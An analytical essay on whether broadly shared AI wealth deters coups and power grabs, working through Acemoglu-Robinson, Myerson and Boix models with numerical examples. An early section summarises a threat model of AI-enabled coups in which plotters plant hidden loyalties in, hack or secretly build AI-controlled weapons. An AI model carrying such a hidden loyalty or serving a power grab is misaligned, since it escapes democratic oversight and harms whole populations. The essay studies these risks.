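# Can sharing AI wealth deter power grabs? Redistribution, elite commitment and theories of democratization

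## The argument that shared AI wealth deters power grabs

Advanced AI may bring enormous wealth to the companies and governments that control it. It may also help one person or a small group take over a state. Some people hope that sharing the wealth widely would make such a takeover harder, because if most people live well under the present order, few will want to help overthrow it. Political economists have long studied similar bargains between rich and poor and between rulers and their supporters, and their theories offer a way to examine that hope.

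A president who has lost an election and intends to stay in office needs some officers to move troops into the capital and others to keep theirs in barracks. He also needs officials to keep carrying out orders and collecting taxes, and engineers to keep the power grid and data centres running. The chief of a leading AI company who wanted to seize the state would start with money and computers instead of an army, but he would also need engineers willing to tamper with the company's systems and colleagues who notice but keep quiet. Any of these people can refuse, stall or call a journalist. Would a share in the wealth that AI produces lead more of them to do so?

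Both men are planning a power grab, which means taking or entrenching control of a state by illegitimate means. One kind is a coup, in which members of the elite or armed forces seize the state illegally. Another is backsliding, in which an elected leader dismantles the checks on his office step by step. A private group can also seize power with its own force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use "coup" for all of these in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. In most of their scenarios, the plotter gets control of autonomous weapons. The weapons' designers may have built them to obey him, or he may plant a hidden loyalty in them, hack them, or secretly build his own arsenal. The other scenarios are military coups and backsliding in which AI supplies strategy and propaganda. All the scenarios assume AI much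 more capable than any that existed when they wrote.

### What people could share

Benefit sharing is any arrangement that spreads gains from AI across a population. The simplest form is income, such as an AI dividend, which is a regular payment to everyone from AI profits, AI taxes or publicly held AI assets. A payment is a transfer if the recipient has no ownership claim to it and the payer or the law can stop it. People could instead own assets, such as shares in AI companies, which they could sell, leave to their children or defend in court. Or they could get AI capabilities, meaning the use of AI systems.

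Transfers, ownership and access to AI systems differ most when somebody tries to take them away. A person who lives on transfers can protest or vote. An owner also has a legal claim, though its value depends on the courts that enforce it. Someone with a capable AI system can use it to work out what a plotter is doing and to organise against him. This is why Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent groups, and why *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, recommends sharing them widely wherever that is safe. The same guide describes a future in which those in charge chose to be generous, so most people are far richer than today's richest but have no political power. Anyone who argues that income protects against power grabs therefore has to explain how income gives people political power.

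### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A power grab needs the cooperation or acquiescence of many people.
2. Those people weigh their material stake in the present order when they decide whether to go along.
3. Broad sharing makes that stake larger than what the plotters can offer.
4. People expect the sharing to last.
5. Sharing does not itself give plotters more motive or more leverage.

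Historical evidence supports the first premise fairly well. Forethought observes that even dictators have relied on soldiers, civil servants and a working population. But the "many people" in the premise may include only a few active helpers, while the rest just have to stand aside. Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Sharing wealth would therefore have to make bystanders willing to take risks, which is harder than making them content. And if AI can do the work of the soldiers and officials, the plotter no longer needs their consent, so their stake in the present order no longer matters to him.

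A small calculation shows how material stakes enter a person's decision. Suppose that plotters approach a colonel. Without her the plot succeeds with probability q, and her help raises that probability by h. The plotters promise her a reward B, and she thinks they will pay it with probability r. If the present order falls she loses L, which includes her share of AI wealth. If she joins and the plot fails, she suffers a punishment worth K. Leaving aside any threats against those who refuse, she gains by joining only if

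(q + h) × r × B > h × L + (1 − q − h) × K.

Benefit sharing works by raising L, which the inequality multiplies by h, the amount the colonel's help adds to the plot's chance of success. If q is 40%, her help adds 20 percentage points, she thinks the plotters are as likely as not to keep their word, L is $1 million and K is $2 million, then her price is about $3.3 million. Raising L to $3 million increases her price to about $4.7 million. For a private whose help adds a tenth of a percentage point, the same increase in L raises the price by only about $10,000, because he will keep or lose his dividend almost regardless of what he does.

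So a dividend deters people whose single decision matters, or groups who decide together, much more than it deters scattered individuals. Its effect also depends heavily on what people expect others to do. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. But coups often succeed because they look inevitable. An officer who believes the plot will succeed with or without her puts h at zero, so the size of her dividend doesn't affect her choice.

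L also includes only what the takeover would destroy. If the plotters convince the public that they will continue the payments, even a generous dividend gives nobody a reason to resist. The deterrent depends on people trusting the present government, but not the plotters, to keep paying.

The third premise looks weak if one counts only money. Plotters who capture a country's AI wealth can divide it among far fewer people. If 100 million citizens share it equally and the plotters need 10,000 helpers, they could in principle offer each helper 10,000 times an equal share. The usual reply is that extra money is worth less to people who already have plenty, so a well-off officer would not risk prison to get more. That seems plausible for many people, but officers also join plots for rank, out of conviction, or from fear of a rival faction, and a dividend does little to weaken those motives.

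The argument needs a reason to expect sharing to last. Governments today have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, who work, pay taxes and may rebel, but 80,000 Hours warns that automation could remove those reasons. The last premise may also fail, because sharing could itself encourage a power grab. Whoever pays for it would gain by ending it, which gives them a motive to seize power, and the people who administer the payments could threaten to cut off anyone who resists them.

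Cause and effect may also run the other way. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, imagines a future in which so many companies and institutions hold powerful AI that nobody can assemble a majority of them behind a coup. Democratic rules would then survive, and voters could tax the owners of AI heavily, an outcome he considers "pretty likely". Because the spread of power could both prevent coups and allow redistribution, a country with generous redistribution and no coups is weak evidence that redistribution prevents coups.

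### Theories that bear on the argument

Distributive-conflict theories explain the rise and collapse of democracy as the result of a struggle between rich and poor over redistribution. In Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), the elite and the citizens want different political institutions because institutions determine both who gets what today and who will hold power in the future.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed selectorate theory to explain how leaders stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a formal or practical chance of becoming one of the leader's supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs, so he has to reward its members.

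### Promises that nobody can enforce

Both bodies of theory emphasize the commitment problem, in which a promise that would benefit both sides fails because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop that. For example, a company might offer its engineers a tenth of its profits forever if they build the system that will replace them. Both sides could gain from the deal. But if the finished system also puts the company beyond the reach of the courts, the engineers can foresee that it will stop paying, so they will refuse. Ordinary businesses solve this problem with contracts, but people who control a state have no court above them to enforce their promises.

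*The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory test of the idea. The theorem holds that people will agree on efficient policies if bargaining is frictionless, regardless of how bargaining power is divided. In the experiment, participants reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when committing required shifting political power between them. A laboratory game has much lower stakes than a struggle over a state, so the result supports the logic of the problem but is weak evidence of how large the problem is in politics.

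The most obvious difficulty with benefit sharing is that an elite cannot bind itself to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) base their account of nineteenth-century reform on this problem, arguing in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that current transfers do not ensure future ones, whereas extending the vote changes who decides on them. The owners of AI companies might likewise offer a generous dividend while they still need permits, workers and public patience, then lose interest in paying it once they need none of these. A law guaranteeing the dividend may not be enough. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state and so strengthen his potential challengers. If the same is true of AI wealth, the law would bind a ruler only where people he does not control run part of the government.

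The majority has the opposite problem, because it cannot commit to keeping taxes moderate. Voters might benefit from promising the rich low taxes, since rich people who expect them have less reason to finance a coup. But today's voters cannot bind the voters of the next decade, who will gain more from raising taxes if society is more unequal. If AI concentrates income in a few firms, their owners may not believe any promise that the first AI tax won't be followed by others.

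Plotters have a commitment problem as well, and it works in favour of the existing order. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who needs captains to fight for him. Each captain bears a cost c in battle, and their side wins with probability p. After a victory the leader is supposed to pay each captain an income y until the next challenger appears. Challengers arrive at random at an average rate λ and captains discount the future at a rate δ, so this income is worth y/(δ + λ). A captain will fight only if

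y ≥ c(δ + λ)/p.

The captain needs at least 5 a year if the cost is 10, the odds are even, the discount rate is 5% a year and a challenger appears every five years on average.

Once he has won, however, the leader would rather keep the money he promised his captains. If he could cheat them without consequences, they would foresee it and none of them would fight. If a cheated captain would be the only one to desert, the leader can credibly promise to pay only a limited force. He does better by gathering his captains in a court, where they can share information and a complaint from one can turn them all against him. A leader thus becomes stronger by giving his supporters the means to depose him. Myerson notes that the same problem is crucial in selectorate theory, where supporters must decide whether to trust a new leader.

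A plotter who recruits generals also has reason to mistrust what they will do afterwards. Armies that could prop up a regime have often set up their own instead, a pattern that *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, by Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, tries to explain.

In the colonel's calculation, doubts about whether the plotters will keep their promises lower r and raise the reward she would require to help them, even in a country that shares nothing. AI could deepen those doubts. Forethought warns that a new ruler might replace even his closest allies with AI systems. Captains he will never need again have no way to punish him for breaking his promises. A colonel who expects this has a good reason to refuse to help, whatever the size of her dividend.

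Paying helpers in advance solves part of the problem, because they do not have to trust the leader for that money. In Myerson's model, a leader without a court can win over a new captain by paying y/λ before the battle, which in the example above is 25, or five years' income. Even then, he cannot credibly keep as large a force as he would like. But the head of a very rich AI company could afford such payments more easily than most plotters in history.

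## Why elites facing revolt grant votes instead of promising transfers

A plotter can pay a few captains in advance, but an elite that wants to keep a whole population quiet must convince people that they will receive an income for years to come. Acemoglu and Robinson built their 2000 model around this problem to explain why, during the nineteenth century, Britain's propertied classes gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Taxes did rise, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% by 1927. If the rich feared unrest, they could have paid the poor directly and kept control of the state, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have believed the payments would last.

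### Two classes and a threat of revolt

The model has a poor majority, which makes up a share λ of the population, and a rich elite, which at first holds all political power. Everyone owns some capital, a single quantity that stands for land, machines and skills together. Take a country where 80% of the people are poor. Each poor person has 0.5 units of capital and each rich person has 3, so the average, H, is exactly 1. (Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor have at least 1 unit each, but doubling every holding would change none of the comparisons below.)

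A unit of capital produces A in the market economy or a smaller amount B at home. In the example, A is 1 and B is 0.6. The government can tax only market income. It taxes all of it at a single rate τ and divides the proceeds equally among everyone. It cannot tax only the rich or pay only the poor, but the rich still pay more than they get back because they earn more.

Home production limits the tax rate. An owner keeps (1 − τ)A from each unit of capital in the market. If that falls below B, he earns more by moving his capital into home production, where it isn't taxed. The highest rate that raises any revenue is therefore (A − B)/A, or 40% in the example.

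If the elite pay no transfers, a poor person lives on 0.50 per period. In a democracy the poor are the majority and vote for the 40% tax. Each poor person then keeps 0.30 after tax and receives 0.40 from the common fund, for a total of 0.70. A rich person's income falls from 3 to 2.2.

The poor can also revolt. In this model, a revolt always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, but the fighting destroys part of the country's capital. The poor divide the surviving fraction μ among themselves, so each receives μAH/λ in every later period, or 0.65 if 52% of the capital survives. The revolution constraint is the condition under which the excluded majority would rather revolt than accept what the elite offers. Here the poor would revolt if the elite offered nothing, since they would get 0.65 instead of 0.50, but they would not revolt against a democracy that gives them 0.70.

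In each period, conditions favour revolt with probability q. Otherwise μ is zero, so a revolt would destroy everything worth taking. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret a low q as a sign that the poor are badly organised and seldom get a chance to revolt. When q is high, the poor can threaten the elite almost every year.

Each period runs in the same order:

1. Both classes learn whether a revolt is possible.
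2. The elite either extend the vote to everyone, permanently, or keep power and choose the tax rate.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and do not revolt, they choose the tax rate.
4. People put their capital to use and collect their incomes.

The elite thus set this period's transfer before the poor decide whether to revolt, but they cannot commit to a transfer in the next period. The poor know in advance that when no revolt is possible, the elite will have no reason to pay and will set the tax at zero.

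### Why a rare threat leads to the vote

Suppose that a threat arises and the elite offer the largest transfer they can while keeping the vote to themselves. A poor person gets 0.70 now, exactly as much as in a democracy. In any later period he gets 0.70 if the threat has returned and 0.50 if it hasn't, which averages 0.50 + 0.20q. With a discount factor of 0.9, income one period later counts for nine-tenths as much, and all the later periods together count for nine times as much as the present one. The offer is therefore worth

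0.70 + 9 × (0.50 + 0.20q) = 5.2 + 1.8q.

A revolt is worth ten times 0.65, or 6.5. The poor accept the transfer only if q is at least about 0.72.

The general formula for this threshold, which Acemoglu and Robinson call q*, shows where the number comes from. Write d for a poor person's income in a democracy, r for his income after a revolt, β for the discount factor and T for the most that he can gain from transfers in one period after paying his own taxes. Then

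q* = 1 − (d − r)/(βT).

In every quiet period, the poor go without the T they would receive under democracy. They tolerate this as long as the average discounted loss, β(1 − q)T, is no larger than democracy's advantage over revolt. In the example, that advantage is only 0.05 per period and they lose 0.20 in each quiet period, so they tolerate the loss only if quiet periods are rare.

Proposition 1 in the 2000 paper follows from this comparison. If q is below q*, the elite respond to the first threat by extending the vote. If q is above q*, they keep power and pay transfers whenever the threat returns, but only as much as they need to prevent revolt. If a threat arises in nine periods out of ten, for example, a tax of 33% is enough. Voters would choose 40%, so the elite prefer transfers whenever transfers can prevent revolt.

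In the model, the elite can satisfy a well-organised working class with money instead of the vote, because the workers will be strong enough next year to demand the next payment. A poorly organised majority cannot count on another chance, so when it has the upper hand it insists on the vote, which will last after its power fades. The vote plays the same part as the court in Myerson's model, where a leader makes his promises believable by giving his captains the means to punish him. But a weak majority may wait a long time for its opportunity. If q, the chance of a threat in each period, is 0.1, the first threat takes ten periods to arrive on average, and the elite pay nothing until then.

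Inequality makes transfers less effective. If each rich person in the example had 3.5 units of capital instead of 3, revolt would yield more loot and q* would rise from 0.72 to about 0.88. At 4 units, revolt would give the poor as much as democracy does. Above that, even the vote would not stop them from revolting. A lower tax ceiling has a similar effect. If capital were three-quarters as productive at home as in the market, voters could tax only 25% of income and democracy would give the poor 0.625, less than they could get by revolting. If a country is so equal that the poor have nothing to gain from revolt, the elite never have to offer them the vote.

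### Britain and Bismarck's Germany

Acemoglu and Robinson use q to explain why Germany and Britain took different paths. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had a strong labour movement and by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, the Social Democratic Party. Britain had no strong socialist party, and in their account its trade unions mattered little. Yet Britain extended the vote in 1867 and 1884, while the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, created a welfare state and left power with the old elite. They quote a historical assessment that Bismarck wanted to avoid revolution through timely social reform and to reconcile the working classes to the state. In the model's terms, German workers could accept benefits in place of power because they were organised well enough to defend those benefits.

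The German case does not fit this account neatly. German men over 25 could vote after 1870. But parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside, so Acemoglu and Robinson treat the empire as an oligarchy. Bismarck's programme was also a standing system, whereas the transfers in the model start and stop with the threat of revolt.

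Germany became a democracy in 1919, after military defeat had brought the country close to revolution, and large-scale redistribution followed in the 1920s. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the delay in democratization with a version of their model in which people can invest. In this version, the elite uses transfers to end the first threat of revolution, then stops making them. Inequality grows again, and a later crisis forces the elite to give up power.

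The comparison illustrates the theory, but two countries are too few to establish it. Nobody measured q in either country, and the strength of a socialist party is only a rough proxy for it. The British case also depends on how one interprets the motives of politicians such as Earl Grey, the prime minister who told parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform to prevent revolution.

### The correction to Proposition 1

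In 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to Proposition 1. The example shows the error in the printed version. Suppose q is 0.4, well below the threshold of 0.72. Under the printed proposition, the elite must grant the vote at the first threat, because the poor would revolt if they received only money. But the poor would also expect the elite to grant the vote at the next threat, which makes a delay easier to accept. The table gives the value to a poor person of each possible course of events, measured from the moment a threat arises.

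| Chance that a threat arises in a period (q) | Transfers at every threat, never the vote | Transfer now, vote at the next threat | Revolt now | Vote now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.38 | 6.15 | 6.50 | 7.00 |
| 0.4 | 5.92 | 6.77 | 6.50 | 7.00 |
| 0.9 | 6.82 | 6.98 | 6.50 | 7.00 |

At q = 0.4, the poor would rather accept a transfer now and the vote at the next threat than revolt. The elite can therefore safely postpone democracy and save some taxes. But if they postpone it at every threat, the poor get only transfers, which are worth too little to prevent revolt. So if everyone expected the elite to grant the vote, they would want to delay, but if everyone expected them to keep delaying, they would have to grant it. This problem arises for every q between about 0.21 and 0.72. The printed proposition holds outside that range, because below 0.21 the next threat is so far off that the poor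 refuse to wait, and above 0.72 transfers are enough to prevent revolt.

In the middle range, each side has to act unpredictably. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, finds this behaviour in a related model where sharing power also makes it easier for the opposition to overthrow the ruler later. The opposition sometimes accepts a temporary payment because it expects a stronger position once the ruler shares power. The ruler sometimes offers only a temporary payment in the hope that the opposition will accept, and the opposition sometimes refuses.

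In the example with q at 0.4, the two sides' behaviour is in equilibrium when the elite grant the vote at about 32% of threats and the poor revolt after about 4% of the offers of money alone. Because the elite would lose everything they own in a revolt, even this 4% risk cancels out what they would save by delaying. In the published result, revolution never happens because the elite always offer enough to prevent it. Here it can happen, even though both sides would have preferred an immediate extension of the vote.

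The trouble comes partly from treating democracy as all or nothing. In the 2000 model, the vote gives the poor 7.0, more than the 6.5 they need to stay peaceful, and this bonus makes waiting attractive. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020) responded to the correction with a version in which the elite can choose how much to democratize. The elite can then concede just enough to prevent a revolt, leaving no bonus to wait for. According to Paine, a continuous choice removes the middle range unless sharing power also strengthens the opposition's threat. Without the middle range, the dividing line in the example is 0.72 again.

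Suppose the elite could make a partial concession by guaranteeing the poor some net payment in quiet periods as well. At q = 0.4, a guarantee of about 0.11 would be enough to prevent revolt, slightly more than half of the 0.20 that full democracy provides. But the guarantee works only if the elite cannot withdraw it once the danger has passed, so the poor would still need some lasting power over political decisions.

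In another paper, *Democratization or Repression*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor may take a small concession as a sign of weakness and respond with more unrest and more radical demands. The elite may then have to choose between repression and full democracy. This explanation for granting the vote does not depend on how often threats recur, so it may account for a country that democratized under pressure as well as the 2000 model does.

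### The assumptions behind the result

Revolts always succeed in the 2000 model, so the elite always prefer democracy to the total ruin a revolt would bring. An elite that thought a revolt could fail might choose to fight. In the example, untaxed rule for ever is worth 30 to a rich person and democracy is worth 22. If a failed revolt did the rich no harm and ended the danger for good, they would rather face a revolt than grant the vote whenever the revolt's chance of success was below about 27%.

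Paine adds that a ruler may also prefer to fight while he is strong because the opposition could use any power he shares against him. In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among three warring parties. The minister of defence later turned his troops on the government and had won by 1982. Both sides might have gained from a promise not to exploit the new balance of power, but the opposition had no way to make one credible.

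The poor in the model also act as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by supposing that rebels can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who stays at home, so nobody gains by letting others take the risks. They set aside a second problem, which is that people may stay at home because they expect everyone else to. Ova (2026) builds a theoretical argument about media around this problem in *Crisis without Collapse*. People in a crowded square can see how many others share their grievance, and they know that the others can see it too. Readers of personalised feeds may have the same grievance without knowing that they share it, and in Ova's model they revolt only under extreme conditions. Ova does not test this result on real protests. If it holds, personalised media would lower q and make any transfers that an elite pays out of fear less reliable.

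Finally, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the vote is hard to take away once people have gained it and formed parties, though they acknowledge that coups happen. Their own account of France shows that voters can still lose it. The Second Republic introduced universal male suffrage in 1849. A law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the year after.

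The example is very sensitive to this assumption. A chance of only about 4% per period that the poor lose the vote and return permanently to an income of 0.50 would make revolt more attractive than democracy. The vote is then a better promise than a transfer, but somebody still has to enforce it. Paine considers rulers who can shut down parliaments or cancel elections, and finds that giving the opposition more real power can help protect a deal because the opposition can then defend it. However, it can also make the opposition more likely to attack, or make the ruler unwilling to share power in the first place.

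In the main version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, each side responds only to the present situation and ignores whether the other has kept its word. In an appendix, they let behaviour depend on the past. Temporary transfers can then prevent revolt at lower values of q, but below some threshold the elite still have to extend the vote. A record of honest payment might therefore help an elite somewhat, but it would not be enough if the threat of revolt almost never returned.

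### An AI dividend from people who keep all political power

Suppose a small group owns the most productive AI systems, controls the government and pays everyone else an AI dividend. In the model, this dividend is the transfer that the elite choose when they fear a revolt. Its size depends on what the recipients could get by revolting and on how often they can try. A generous payment this year may mean only that the owners feel threatened this year, and they would pay nothing if the threat disappeared.

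The owners' wealth does not make their promise more credible in this framework. If AI multiplied everyone's output by ten, both at home and in the market, every income in the example would rise tenfold, including the income from revolt, and q* would still be 0.72. If the gains went mainly to the owners, the threshold would rise and transfers would become less adequate. However, the model assumes that an extra unit of income matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. People who already live comfortably might care less about seizing the rest, which would make them easier to satisfy than in the model.

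In the model, the recipients' best strategy depends on how long they expect to keep their leverage. If the owners will need workers' cooperation and public consent for only a few more years, the recipients should use that time to gain control over the dividend, even if that means accepting a smaller one at first. If they expect to be able to threaten the owners repeatedly, they can rely more on the payments, though the owners will then have less reason to share power.

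This second possibility complicates the claim that sharing wealth protects against power grabs. In the model, transfers prevent the poor from overthrowing the elite whether or not the elite came to power lawfully. A group that had already seized a state could use an AI dividend in the same way, paying just enough to make resistance unattractive. Paine gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which responded to the Arab Spring protests of 2011 with temporary economic concessions and left its political institutions unchanged. A dividend might thus discourage people both from helping a plotter seize power and from removing him afterwards.

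Giving people a vote on the dividend helps only if the vote decides something. Acemoglu (2025), in his *Nobel Lecture*, distinguishes the power that formal rules confer from the power that groups have in practice, which depends on their resources, organisation and ability to sway legislators or threaten violence. Voters in Imperial Germany had some formal power, but the parliament they elected could not choose ministers. Citizens might likewise elect the board of an AI dividend fund while the companies decide how much profit to report and whether to pay it into the fund. Such a vote would not let the majority set the tax, as the model requires.

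Giving people assets could have a longer-lasting effect than giving them income. In the investment version of the 2000 model, the poor cannot at first afford an investment that would make their capital grow. If one round of transfers lets them afford it, they keep accumulating capital after the transfers stop, and inequality no longer widens. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest South Korea and Taiwan as examples. Under the threat of communism, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both countries stayed relatively equal, and neither became a democracy until much later.

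A one-time grant of AI capital might have a similar effect if its value kept pace with the owners' wealth and the owners could not take it back. The land reforms made many families permanently better off, but they also eased the pressure on rulers to give up power.

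## When the rich gain by overthrowing democracy

An elite that grants the vote to avoid a revolution may later try to take it back, because the danger of revolt can pass while voters go on taxing the rich. In Argentina, all men could effectively vote from 1912, but a coup ended democracy in 1930. Democracy returned in 1946, fell in 1955, returned in 1973, fell in 1976 and returned in 1983. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) extended their earlier model to explain why countries such as Argentina moved in and out of democracy while most of northern Europe stayed democratic.

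### The tax that voters choose

This model has the same two classes, single tax rate and equal payments as the earlier one, but no fixed ceiling on the tax rate. Instead, taxation wastes some income, and the waste grows faster as the rate rises.

Suppose a poor voter earns half the average income. If the government collects one more dollar per person, she pays 50 cents of it and gets back a dollar minus the waste. She will therefore vote for higher taxes until the last dollar collected wastes 50 cents. If she earned three-quarters of the average, she would stop when the waste reached 25 cents. In general, if the poor make up a share λ of the population and own a share θ of the country's assets, they choose the tax rate τ at which

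c′(τ) = 1 − θ/λ,

where c′(τ) is the waste from the last dollar collected. In a country where everyone owned the same amount, the right-hand side would be zero and nobody would vote for a tax. Inequality hurts the rich in two ways under democracy, because voters choose a higher rate and the rich pay a larger share of the revenue.

### When a coup pays

A coup lets the elite abolish the tax, but the disorder destroys part of everyone's income that year. The coup constraint is the condition under which the elite would rather overthrow democracy than go on paying its taxes. In the model, a rich person gains from a coup if

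t + β(E − D) > (1 − φ)y.

Here t is his net tax this year, y is his income this year and φ is the fraction of income that survives the disorder. E is the value of his income from next year on under elite rule, D is its value under democracy, and β is the discount factor.

Suppose a rich person earns 10 a year, pays 0.2 in net tax and has a discount factor of 0.9. If he expects to pay this tax for ever, its present value is 0.2/(1 − 0.9), or 2. A coup that destroys 30% of one year's income would cost him 3, so he accepts the tax. The table shows what could change his mind, assuming that a coup would end taxation for good. In the recession case, his income falls to 5 this year and recovers next year.

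| Situation | Tax saved by a coup | Income destroyed | Does a coup pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 2.0 | 3.0 | No |
| Net tax doubles | 4.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| A coup destroys only 10% of income | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recession | 1.9 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Recession, and voters waive this year's tax | 1.8 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Recession, and voters cut the tax by a quarter for ever | 1.4 | 1.5 | No |

A recession makes a coup more attractive to the rich because they have less income to lose, while most of the tax they hope to avoid lies in the future. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the coups in Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976 all happened during economic difficulty.

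The last two rows show the commitment problem. Permanently cutting the tax by a quarter would prevent the coup and leave both sides better off, since voters would keep three-quarters of their revenue and nobody would suffer the disorder. But next year a coup will again cost the rich person 3, and voters will have no reason to keep the tax low. He therefore trusts only the relief he gets this year, and even a full year without tax is too little to stop him.

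In a milder recession, temporary tax relief can be enough to prevent a coup. If his income fell only to 6.2, he would gain slightly from a coup at the usual tax rate, but not if voters waived the tax for the year. Acemoglu and Robinson call such a democracy "semi-consolidated". It survives, but the threat of a coup limits how much voters can take from the rich.

Frequent recessions can make a coup less attractive to the rich. If voters expect to face the threat of a coup often, they will have to lower taxes often, so the rich can expect a lighter tax burden on average without relying on a promise. Well-organised workers could rely on transfers in the earlier model for much the same reason.

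### Why unequal countries swing between regimes

High inequality makes both revolutions and coups more attractive, and people lose less by attempting either during a recession. In the model, the elite grant the vote during one recession to prevent a revolution. Voters then tax heavily, even though they expect to lose power. In a later recession the elite take power back and keep it until another crisis forces them to extend the vote again. Redistribution is highest when inequality is moderate, because voters then have a good reason to tax the rich but democracy still survives.

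This pattern resembles Argentina's history, and it would also explain why government spending has been less steady in Latin America than in richer regions. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a standard deviation in the yearly growth of transfers of 22.4% in Latin America and 4.4% in industrialised countries between 1970 and 1995. These figures are weak evidence for the theory because debt crises and swings in export prices can also disrupt a government's budget.

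Some of the model's assumptions make coups look too easy. If a coup costs at most one year's income and the discount factor is 0.9, the rich should overthrow any democracy in which they pay more than 10% of their income in net tax. Rich people in many stable democracies pay more than that. One likely reason these democracies survive is that real coups can fail, whereas those in the model always succeed. If a coup had only an even chance of success, the rich person whose tax had doubled to 0.4 could expect to save two years' income, so a coup that cost him three would no longer be worthwhile. The model also rules out a revolt immediately after a coup, although real plotters have to worry about strikes and street protests from the first day.

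The rich also need soldiers to overthrow a democracy, and according to Acemoglu and Ticchi, a strong army is itself a threat to a new democracy until someone reforms the army. A rich person who backs a coup may also be robbed by the new ruler. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that their model doesn't cover dictatorships hostile to the rich.

### Making a promise of moderate taxes believable

A constitution that limits taxes could in principle solve the majority's commitment problem. In the example, a limit that reduced the net tax from 0.2 to 0.15 would prevent a coup even in the recession, and poor voters would benefit by avoiding the disorder. But the limit has to last, and the rich might reasonably expect voters to amend it once they were strong enough. The United States constitution, for example, prevented the federal government from using income taxes only until the Sixteenth Amendment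 in 1913.

Another way to reassure the rich is to give them extra influence over democratic decisions. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that Augusto Pinochet's constitution may have helped Chile return to democracy smoothly. It gave conservative rural areas more seats than their populations justified, so the elite had less to fear from elections, but this also meant less redistribution. If the elite had even more influence, citizens would gain so little from democracy that they might revolt anyway. Companies with a veto over AI taxes would likewise have little reason to overthrow the government, but they could also keep the AI dividend close to zero.

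Expectations can also help protect democracy. Some investments, such as those that depend on foreign trade, pay better under democracy. People make more of these investments when they expect democracy to last, and a coup then destroys more income. Acemoglu and Robinson find that the same country can therefore have a stable democracy or, if people expect a coup and invest less, an unstable one.

### Boix on inequality, mobile wealth and repression

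In the model that political scientist Carles Boix presents in *Democracy and Inequality* (2001), the rich accept democracy if its taxes would cost them less than keeping other people from voting. Their choice depends mainly on how unequal incomes are, how easily wealth can escape taxation, and how much repression costs.

Suppose democracy would cost the rich 4 in taxes and repression would cost them 3. If nobody would fight back, they choose repression. If the excluded would fight, the outcome depends on each side's political resources, meaning the people and equipment it can use to repress or rebel. With 60% of these resources, the rich can expect repression to save them 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, in taxes. That is less than repression costs, so they accept democracy. They might choose repression if inequality rose and the expected tax increased from 4 to 6, because repression would then save them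 3.6, which is more than the 3 it costs.

Boix also includes a middle class. The rich can offer it a share of power and exclude only the poor, which the middle class prefers to universal suffrage. The rich find this attractive when middle-class incomes are close to their own and the two groups want similar taxes. Once the incomes of the poor have caught up as well, there is little to gain by excluding them, and everyone can get the vote peacefully.

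The second factor is asset specificity, or how hard it is to move or hide an asset from a government that would tax or seize it. Voters can tax a landowner's fields almost to the point of confiscation because he cannot take them abroad, which gives him good reason to pay for repression. A merchant has less to fear, since voters who know he can move his money will keep his taxes moderate. Boix argues that economic development favours democracy largely because it replaces land and mines with more mobile wealth, such as skills and financial capital.

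The theory also accounts for rich dictatorships. Boix finds that among countries with incomes above $8,000 per person between 1950 and 1990, those that exported no oil had at least an 80% chance of being democracies, compared with 30% for those that earned half or more of their export revenue from oil. As Boix says, owners of oil fields would have much to fear from voters. But oil revenue also lets a government manage without its citizens' taxes, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

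A revolution might end the conflict if the new rulers divided the immobile wealth equally, but Boix thinks that whether this works depends on economies of scale. Small farms can work well, so land reform can create a lasting class of small owners. An oil industry works better under central management, and the people who manage it for the nation may gradually become its real owners. The old conflict then begins again with a new elite. Large AI systems are somewhat like the oil industry in this respect. A thousandth of a data centre is of little use by itself, and even if every citizen held an equal share in an AI company, a few people would still run it.

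Boix is more hopeful than Acemoglu and Robinson that voters can restrain themselves. If lower taxes lead to faster growth, patient voters may prefer them because there will be more to tax later. Individual voters may be too impatient for this, but strong parties and unions plan further ahead and can hold their members to a bargain. Such organisations matter mainly when the two sides are evenly matched. The rich do not need a bargain if workers are too weak to threaten them, and they accept democracy without one if workers are very strong. Fast growth from AI would increase the reward for restraint, but the rich would still have to believe that the organisations making the promise would survive.

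### Where the two theories disagree

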